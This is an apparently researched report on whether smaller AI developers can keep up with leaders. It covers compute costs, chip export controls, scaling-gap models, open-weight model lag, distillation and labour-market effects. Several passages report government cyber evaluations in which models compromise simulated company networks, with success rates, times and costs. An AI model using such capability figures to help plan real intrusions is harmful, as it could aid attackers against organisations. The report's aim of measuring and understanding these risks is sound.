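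OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so their growth depends on the companies that build data centers. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle raised $255 billion from investors in roughly the first five months of 2026, more than twice what they raised in all of 2025. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that analysts expected about $730 billion of capital spending on AI for the year, up from the $485 billion they expected in January.

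The five companies' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year, and the cash from their operations by about 23%. Epoch AI estimated that spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. If both trends continued from there, spending would be 38% higher than cash after one year and 91% higher after two. By that second year, the companies would have to cover nearly half of their capital spending with money from investors or their reserves.

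Some developers are already spending more cash than their operations bring in. The Next Web reported in October, in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, that free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, had turned negative at Alphabet and Meta. Amazon's had fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to the same article. The Decoder notes that all five companies remain profitable and that all except Oracle hold large cash reserves, so they could slow down without failing.

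Investors became more doubtful in the autumn. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026), an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. When a company's share price falls by a quarter, raising money by selling shares becomes more expensive, because the company has to sell a third more of them to raise the same amount.

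A shortage of money would not necessarily help weaker developers. Investors might abandon unprofitable start-ups first, while Google could keep paying for AI with income from its other businesses. Money was also not yet the main limit in the summer of 2026, at least for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied the company's plans and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first thing to stop leading developers from adding compute.

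Chips may run short sooner. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could grow faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total grew at that rate while the two companies quadrupled their compute each year, as OpenAI recently did, they would go from 20% of the total to all of it in about three and a half years.

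To keep quadrupling their compute each year after that, the leaders would need the whole industry's compute to quadruple each year too. Chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so industry spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $7 trillion in 2029, or roughly 7% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy. Otherwise, the leaders' spending will have to grow more slowly, and the gap between their budgets and everyone else's may widen more slowly too.

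Before that happens, the leaders' demand can raise costs for smaller developers. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% that year, and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. A developer whose budget stayed the same could therefore rent about 23% less compute.

Electricity is another limit, because developers can't add it as quickly as they can sign contracts. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion up front and takes about two years to build. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and has forecast a "low double-digit" number for 2027. Reaching 12 gigawatts would take about $380 billion of construction, although its suppliers would pay most of this at first. The International Energy Agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment to hold back construction, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA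 Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Companies that reserved sites and power early will have an advantage over later ones, no matter how much the later ones are willing to pay.

### Kept out by policy

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which limits Chinese developers largely regardless of what they can afford. Some Chinese companies therefore rented the chips in other countries. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

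In July 2026, Moonshot released a model that rivaled leading American ones on important benchmarks. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips.

Chinese data centers may not be able to make up for the loss soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large data center in Horinger, in northern China, has 7% as much computing capacity as Colossus 2, the largest in the world. Private investors and the Chinese government could provide more money, but they can't buy chips that American law bars from sale.

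Moonshot was paying for overseas compute and producing competitive models with it. If it falls behind in 2027 because it has lost that compute, that will be evidence of the effect of export controls, but only weak evidence that training has become too expensive for smaller developers.

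## Do diminishing returns let weaker developers catch up?

Weaker developers can catch up on tests that have a maximum score, but probably not on the length of tasks their models can complete. Two papers from MIT explain both outcomes mathematically. The best open-weight models have stayed roughly three to eight months behind the best closed ones. Because AI now improves about twice as fast as it used to, each month of delay now means a larger gap in ability.

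### A leader and a $1,000 developer

Gundlach and colleagues imagine two developers that each start with a training budget of $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations. The leader multiplies its budget by 3.57 every year, while the small developer's stays at $1,000. Both gain 1.4-fold a year from better chips and 2.8-fold from better methods, so the small developer's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold.

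Under the 2022 curve, 10^20 operations leave a reducible loss of about 0.85. The gap in loss after t years is then

Gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(-0.155t) − 14.0^(-0.155t))

| Years | Leader's budget | Small developer's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
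| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

Each year the leader removes about 34% of its remaining reducible loss, and the small developer removes about 19%. They start with the same amount, so the leader pulls away. After a few years, though, the leader has so little left to remove that 34% of it is less than 19% of what the small developer has left. The gap peaks when the two yearly improvements are equal. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives

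t = ln(ln 14.0 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

A lower scaling exponent delays the peak proportionally. With an exponent of 0.057, which Gundlach and colleagues take from the 2020 work, the formula puts the peak at 9.1 years, compared with their estimate of about 10. The exponent doesn't change the height of the peak, which is about 24% of the reducible loss both developers started with.

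The formula counts time from when the small developer's budget was still enough for a leading model. Gundlach and colleagues date this to 2017 for a budget of $1,000. By the same formula, a developer that froze its budget at GPT-4's level in March 2023 would have been furthest behind in mid-2026.

No leader could keep up this growth for long. After 20 years its budget would exceed $100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly economic output. But when Gundlach and colleagues let the leader's investment stall after five years, the gap hardly changed, because by then extra spending brought very little improvement.

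To show what a gap in loss means, they calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. The judge would need about 2.65 divided by the gap, which is 13 tokens when the gap peaks, 30 after ten years, and about 220, roughly a long paragraph, after 20 years. A human reader would need much more text, but the models would still be far from identical.

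In the table, the small developer's reducible loss after ten years is only 0.088 higher than the leader's, but it is seven times as high, and that ratio keeps growing. Whether the small developer is catching up depends on whether the difference or the ratio matters more to users.

### Which scores converge?

Fogelson and colleagues generalize the argument to any score that changes smoothly with compute and never falls as compute grows. They keep the same two developers, one with faster-growing effective compute, and prove two theorems about the long run.

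First, if a score has an upper bound, the gap between two developers always closes, because both keep improving and approach the same limit. The leader gets there sooner but then can't improve any further. This applies to accuracy on any fixed test and also to loss, which has a lower bound instead.

The second theorem covers scores with no upper bound. If the score's growth eventually follows a regular pattern, the gap closes only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. For example, suppose two developers' compute grows 14-fold and 3.92-fold a year. The logarithms of their compute then grow linearly, one about 1.93 times as fast as the other. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a constant difference of ln 1.93, or about 0.66. A score that grew as the logarithm of the logarithm of compute would therefore keep the leader ahead by a constant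 amount forever.

Very few useful scores grow that slowly. The double logarithm of 10^26 is about 4.1, and squaring the compute, to 10^52, raises it only to about 4.8. In practice, then, the main question is whether the score has a ceiling:

| Score | Growth with compute | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a fixed test | Approaches 100% | Closes |
| An index like the ECI | Proportional to the logarithm | Grows by the same number of points each year |
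| Time horizon | A power of compute | Grows by the same factor each year |

Both theorems concern the distant future. On a score with a ceiling, the gap first widens and may take many years to close. If compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, the conclusions still hold, but convergence takes longer.

### One pair of developers, two scores

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with METR's data. Their leader follows METR's original trend, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months, starting from GPT-4 in March 2023. The small developer starts at the same point but keeps a fixed budget. With slightly updated growth rates for chips and spending, it moves along the same path at 55% of the leader's speed, so its time horizon doubles about every 13 months. Their published constants give these results:

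| Years after GPT-4 | Leader: success on one-hour tasks | Small developer: success on one-hour tasks | Leader: 50% time horizon | Small developer: 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0% | 12.0% | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 2 | 51.3% | 29.5% | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes |
| 4 | 89.1% | 56.3% | 11 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 6 | 98.4% | 79.8% | 123 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 8 | 99.8% | 92.4% | 1,325 hours | 18 hours |

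For the same models, the leader's advantage on one-hour tasks grows to about 33 percentage points and then shrinks to 7, while its time horizon goes from 3 times as long as the weaker developer's after two years to 73 times as long after eight.

The table's figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and actual progress has been faster. The table implies a leading time horizon of about 8 hours in November 2026, but the best public models had reached up to 27 hours by then.

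Which score to use depends on what people want from the model. A cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so people who only want to beat human players don't need a more expensive chess computer. But a company that wants to hand over a month-long project will keep paying for models with longer time horizons.

When mistakes have serious consequences, the value of greater accuracy can keep rising even as accuracy nears 100%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but removes nine out of ten errors. Fogelson and colleagues point out that if users value each tenfold cut in errors equally, the leader's advantage keeps growing.

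The effect of export controls also depends on which measure of capability matters. If a rival needs only to reach a fixed level, such as reliably reproducing a known software flaw, restricting its chips delays it but does not stop it. If the advantage comes from how many targets a country can attack or how fast it can respond, more capability may always help, so restricting the rival's chips may continue to limit it.

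### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are the best available test of catching up, because anyone can run them and most come from developers with less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic. Epoch AI measures how far they lag on the ECI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses its own benchmarks, and its most recent measurement of overall ability is in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute measures the ability to carry out cyberattacks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and Barry does the same in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI.

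| Date | Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Overall ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Overall ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

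These estimates contradict the strongest claims of parity. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, March 2026) argued that open models had already reached frontier performance and that large-scale pretraining gave no lasting advantage. One of its main examples is DeepSeek-R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. But o1 had already shown that the approach worked, and it usually costs less to repeat a result than to achieve it first.

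Much of the disagreement between the estimates comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but it was eight months behind on CAISI's set, which includes tests developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that compares 17 benchmarks, finds a similar pattern, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. A developer may tune its model to public tests or accidentally train on their questions, so private tests are probably the better guide.

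Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored close to the best closed models on the usual benchmarks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to those benchmarks and made it somewhat worse at other tasks. Government testers then gave it a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2 (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

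Tests on which models already score near the maximum also make them look closer in ability than they are. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. An average over both kinds of test would understate the gap on harder work.

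The lag seems larger on longer tasks, which fits Fogelson and colleagues' argument. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on narrow cyber tasks and about seven on long simulated attacks.

Weaker developers can still close particular gaps quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could turn software flaws into complete, working attacks without help. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity. Barry's estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind suggests that the committee's conclusion held for some cyber tasks but not for cyber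 ability as a whole.

### Can a follower keep up on a fixed amount of compute?

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute allow a rough check of the MIT model. DeepSeek's R1 update of May 2025 and its V3.2 of December 2025 each took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so DeepSeek was much like the model's developer with a fixed budget. Its ECI score rose 4.3 points, from 142.2 to 146.5, while the best closed models went from about 147.3 (o3) to 153.5 (Gemini 3 Pro). DeepSeek therefore fell about 2 points further behind.

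Fogelson and colleagues would predict this direction for an index proportional to the logarithm of compute, although 2 points is well within the uncertainty of the scores. Leading developers were also not expanding their largest training runs as quickly as in the model. For example, GPT-5 was trained with less compute than GPT-4.5.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did better than the model suggests. In January 2026 it scored 148.2, less than 2 points below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released five and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about an eleventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5. If methods improve 2.8-fold a year, an elevenfold saving should take about 2.4 years. Either Moonshot had an advantage that the model leaves out, or GPT-5 used its compute less efficiently than it could have.

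### Why a steady lag can hide a growing gap

A lag measures how long ago the leaders had a model as good as the follower's, while a gap measures the difference between their best models today. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (June 2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model only 3.4 months older, with a score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so the lag alone could have given the false impression that GLM-5.2 had almost caught up.

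When progress speeds up, the same number of months contains more improvement. The table below shows how many times longer the leader's time horizon would be than the follower's:

| Follower's lag | Time horizon doubles every 7 months | Time horizon doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 8 months | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |

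A follower that stays six months behind therefore goes from a little over half the leader's time horizon to less than a third. To keep the same relative position, it would have to cut its lag to about three months.

UK AISI found that the lag in cyber ability had narrowed from 6–10 months for models released in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. If cyber ability had sped up as much as METR's time horizon, the leader's advantage at the midpoints of those ranges (8 and 5.5 months) would still have grown, from 2.2 times to 2.9 times. In his July review *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the model was about six months behind, less than earlier models had been, but added that "the months are denser now."

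Direct measurements of the gap also show some widening. On the ECI, it grew from about 7 points in October 2025 to 8 points in early 2026, a change too small to mean much by itself. CAISI's chart shows American models increasing their lead over Chinese ones, a result that Brand and Lambert (2026) highlight in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

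### Cheaper models at the same level

The benefit of falling prices is clearer for people who use AI than for the companies that train it. Gundlach and colleagues model a user with a fixed budget per token. They assume that the price of a given level of performance falls ninefold a year, the slowest of several estimates, and that this lets the user run a model nine times larger each year.

Under the 2022 law, a model nine times larger should also be trained on nine times as much text, which takes 81 times the compute. Better training methods multiply that by another 2.8, so the effective compute behind the best model the user can afford grows about 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the leader. The user can soon afford the best model in existence, which closes the gap.

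The calculation assumes that somebody trains those models and sells access at close to cost. Many people could then use excellent AI even if only a few companies could make it.

Gundlach and colleagues found some evidence of catching up in test scores. Among models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best had moved much closer to the overall leader on a general knowledge test. For models limited to a fixed number of parameters, the gap was constant or widening. The data were sparse, and the general knowledge test has a maximum score.

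Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives other examples. DeepSeek-R1 rivaled o1 at a thirtieth of the price. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

A low price per token can make a model look cheaper to use than it is. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* lists a price of $4.40 per million output tokens, less than half the median of $10 for comparable models. But GLM-5.3 generated 170 million tokens to complete the tests, while the median was 72 million. At these rates, its output would cost slightly more than that of a model with the median price and token count.

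Leading developers also sell cheaper models. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which has similar ability. DeepSeek's model cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less to 41% more than OpenAI's. A weaker developer therefore can't count on having the low end of the market to itself.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, is a shortcut that the MIT papers' equations leave out. A model learns little from each RL attempt, and many attempts fail. A follower can instead train on every token of a stronger model's worked solution, after that model's developer has already paid for the failed attempts.

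The House Homeland Security Committee reports that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using networks of intermediaries and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. If correct, this shows that the developers wanted those outputs, but not how much of their models' ability came from them. The committee was also arguing for new restrictions.

Evidence about individual models is weaker. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They had not proved it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

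Z.ai's next model shows how much a developer can gain without new pretraining. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that GLM-5.3 "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2" and that all the improvement came from later training. Z.ai's score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 51 to 60 in two months, although the index changed slightly in between. The extra training may have included distillation, more RL or both.

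This supports an objection that Gundlach and colleagues raise against their own model. They assume that every developer's model learns to predict the same body of human text, so all of them approach the same limit. But developers can use RL and model-written training text to choose what their models learn, including skills that no human text contains. A leader could then pull ahead in ways that its loss does not measure, though GLM-5.3 suggests that a follower can also catch up in such ways.

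Distillation requires access to the stronger model. Its developer can delay a release, limit it to trusted customers or block certain answers, and a follower that relied entirely on copying would then stop improving. Copying may also transfer some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be why Kimi K3 was weak at building cyberattacks despite high scores elsewhere.

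GLM-5.3's skill at cyberattacks is harder to explain as simple copying, because Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview and Z.ai would have had difficulty collecting its outputs. Z.ai could have learned from other models released later, or the skill may have come from GLM-5.3 getting better at programming in general.

### If progress is no longer shared

In the MIT model, the small developer improves only because it gets the same advances in chips and methods as the leader. Fogelson and colleagues accept that leaders may keep their best methods secret, but argue that the gap on a score with a ceiling will still close eventually, as long as some progress reaches everyone.

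The gap could take a long time to narrow. Suppose the leader's methods still improve 2.8-fold a year but the small developer's improve only 1.5-fold. In the original example, the gap in loss would peak at 0.37 instead of 0.20, and after 4.3 years instead of 3.3. After ten years it would still be 0.26, about three times as large as with full sharing.

Methods that help most in large training runs favor the leading developer, even when every developer knows about them. In the model, they have the same effect as faster growth in the leader's spending.

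Secrecy may matter more now that AI speeds up research. If a leading developer uses unreleased models to find better methods and keeps those methods private too, a smaller part of total progress could be shared, even as total progress accelerates. Distillation works against this, because other developers can train on a model's answers and gain some of what its developer learned without knowing the method.

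### When being slightly ahead is enough

Some rewards depend on rank. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, a leader with 99.9% beats a follower with 99.8%, and the follower gets nothing for having improved from 50%. The leader can keep winning even as the gap approaches zero. Neither theorem covers this case, because each developer's reward depends on the other's score as well as its own.

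In many direct contests, small differences in skill have large effects on who wins. Fogelson and colleagues cite studies of board games such as Hex and Connect Four in which a program's Bradley–Terry strength grows as a power of its training compute. Chance makes such contests less one-sided. If two models' scores are nearly equal and the test is noisy, each wins about half the time.

If Bradley–Terry strength in some business or military contest grew like the time horizons in the earlier example, the leader would beat the developer with a fixed budget 74% of the time after two years, 90% after four and 99% after eight. That developer would lose more often even though its models would improve every year. But Gundlach and colleagues note that in a game with a best possible strategy, the advantage may shrink again as both players approach perfect play.

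## Have small gains had larger effects than people expected?

In business, small gains have had larger effects than people expected. Developers' revenue has grown much faster than forecasters predicted, even in a year when the same forecasters predicted most benchmark scores fairly well. AI has had much less effect on employment and economic growth so far. This may be partly because people hand a task to AI as soon as it is reliable enough to save them money, while a whole job or economy still depends on the steps that AI can't do.

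### When a task becomes worth handing over

Suppose a company pays an accountant $100 to prepare a tax form. An AI system does it for $4, but each wrong form costs the company $500 to find and repair. If the AI gets 80% of forms right, the expected cost is $4 + 0.20 × $500, or $104, so the company keeps the accountant. At 82% the expected cost is $94, and the company gives every form to the AI. If it needs 10,000 forms a year, the figures are:

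| AI's success rate | Expected cost per form with AI | Forms given to AI | Company's yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $104 | 0 | $0 |
| 82% | $94 | 10,000 | $60,000 |
| 90% | $54 | 10,000 | $460,000 |
| 98% | $14 | 10,000 | $860,000 |

With a gain of two percentage points, the company goes from not using AI to relying on it completely. But it saves little at first, and most of the saving comes later. If the AI developer receives the $4, its income jumps from nothing to $40,000 at the threshold and then stays there. The developer's revenue can therefore rise suddenly before its customers have gained much.

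Other companies would switch at different success rates. At 82%, AI is cheaper wherever an error costs less than about $533, and at 98%, wherever an error costs less than $4,800. Halving the error rate doubles the error cost that a user can accept. AI use across an economy jumps only if many tasks cross the threshold at about the same time. Otherwise the separate jumps add up to a fairly smooth rise.

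*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who checks each AI attempt and asks for another until one is right. The expected human time is the time for one check divided by the AI's success rate. If a step takes 8 minutes by hand and 4 minutes to check, AI saves time once it succeeds on more than half of its attempts.

The model allows larger savings when AI does several steps in a row and the worker checks only the last. One of its examples has a hard step that takes 6 minutes by hand, followed by the 8-minute step. When the AI's success rate on the easy step is α, its success rate on the hard one is α^11. The cheapest arrangement at each level of ability works out as follows:

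| AI's success rate on the easy step | On the hard step | What the worker gives to AI | Human time | Minutes saved by the last gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05% | Nothing | 14.0 minutes | |
| 60% | 0.4% | The easy step | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| 70% | 2% | The easy step | 11.7 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 9% | The easy step | 11.0 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 31% | The easy step | 10.4 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 100% | Both steps | 4.0 | 6.4 |

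Returns shrink steadily over the first five rows. At about 92%, giving both steps to the AI becomes faster, and from there each further gain saves much more time. At 95%, the work takes only 7.4 minutes. The model assumes that the final check catches every mistake and that repeated attempts require only checking time, so it overstates AI's usefulness for work where errors are hard to spot.

Demirer and colleagues found some evidence of this pattern in records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. The steps that AI carries out tend to be next to one another in a workflow, and people are more likely to give AI a step when it also does the neighboring ones. These findings fit the model, but they don't show that productivity jumped when people began combining steps. The researchers also had to use a language model to order the steps for most occupations, although a second dataset, ordered by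 people who do the work, gave similar results.

### The steps that AI cannot do

One version of the opposing argument is economists' O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, the quality of a finished good is the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together. If ten tasks each have a quality of 90%, the whole has a quality of 0.9^10, or 35%. Perfecting one task raises that to 39%. But if one task has a quality of only 50%, perfecting the other nine can't raise the whole above 50%.

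An average score can hide such a weakness. Suppose two models both average 90% on the ten steps of a job. One succeeds 90% of the time on every step, so it would complete the whole job 35% of the time. The other always succeeds on nine steps and always fails the tenth, so it would never complete the job. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) therefore recommends that developers report performance separately for each kind of task, so that organisations can weight the results to match their own work.

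The O-ring model also produces sudden changes. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) finds that a company may need to automate several tasks together or none, even when AI improves smoothly. In their model, workers spend the time they save on the remaining tasks and do them better. In EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling. Because the remaining tasks become more valuable, pay can rise under partial automation. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measures that just count the tasks in a job that AI can do will overstate how many workers it displaces.

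Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. Their model calls the scarcest tasks "weak links", because no amount of one task can fully replace another. How easily tasks can replace one another depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which they set below 1. If σ is one-half and all tasks have equal weight, the formula becomes

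Output = 1 / (average of 1/Yi over all tasks)

where Yi is the amount of task i that people or machines carry out. Suppose AI could supply unlimited amounts of some tasks while people did the rest as before. Total output, as a multiple of its starting level, would be:

| Share of tasks that AI supplies without limit | Output if workers stay in the remaining tasks | Output if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
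|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

Unlimited output of 2% of all tasks would make the economy only 2% to 4% bigger, because the remaining tasks would still limit total output. Automating the last few of those tasks, however, would raise output enormously. These weak links therefore delay a jump in output but don't rule it out.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how fast AI might automate the economy. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth keeps accelerating until around 2060, when incomes become infinite and the model breaks down. These figures come from a preliminary draft, and the two economists measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over. In *Why Economists and AI optimists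 talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks weak links account for most of the disagreement about growth between economists and AI researchers.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but hasten its dangers, because a business needs every link in the chain to hold, while an attacker needs to break only one.

### A sudden jump in hacking ability

On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest test of hacking, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to take over the network, while the two newer models did so in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

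| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had spent five months building the network with a security company. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, the network had no deliberate way in, and its design followed many recommended security practices. AISI's chief executive said they had expected it to last "a lot longer".

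The test conditions favored the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The results therefore don't measure how often the public versions would succeed against a company whose security staff were watching. Even a perfect record in 11 runs is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 76%.

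The improvement behind this jump was large. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the average success rate on one set of simulated attacks rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On another set, it rose from 14% to 63% for easy challenges and from 17% to 39% for hard ones, while neither model solved any of the most difficult. The network test showed an even larger jump because a model had to complete the whole attack to succeed.

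Results on the AI Security Institute's earlier 32-step network show the same effect after a smaller gain. The institute ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview ten times each. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three times. The average number of steps rose by only about 38%, but that would have given an attacker who needed to complete all 32 a real chance of success.

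GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have a perfect record, but the newer model's median run took 64% less time and cost 61% less. That could matter a great deal to someone who wanted to attack many networks.

### Little change in jobs so far

AI has not yet had a comparable effect on the economy as a whole. The writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by October 2026.

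Studies of young workers give mixed results. In August 2026, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement. The Banque de France found that French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in others, but found no discernible fall in the total number of workers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

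AI may be affecting the youngest workers first because employers can stop hiring beginners without reorganising everyone else's work. But the Canadian result suggests that some of the decline has other causes, and comparing occupations can't easily separate the effects of AI from those of other changes since late 2022.

Weak links are one possible reason for the small overall effect, but limited use may be enough to explain it. According to Todd, people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If those tasks took an average amount of time and AI halved it, AI would save less than 3% of all working time. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026, but that is still only about 0.1% of world economic output.

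The effect may also come later. Demirer and colleagues point out that steam engines, electricity and computers brought only modest gains until businesses reorganised production around them. In their model, a company can change which steps it gives to AI in the short run, but redesigning jobs takes longer. It isn't clear from the current evidence whether the effect is delayed or permanently small.

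### How the forecasts turned out

Todd found that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

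| Prediction | Who made it | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
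| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| First solution by AI of a famous open mathematics problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters, but models passed Todd's predicted FrontierMath score for the end of 2026 a year early. The researchers' median date of 2054 was about 28 years too late. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027, partly because answering hard questions with known answers seemed very different from having new ideas.

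A second set of forecasts was also too low. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on its panel expected a LiveCodeBench Pro score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Todd belongs to the same panel, so the two reviews partly count the same surprise twice.

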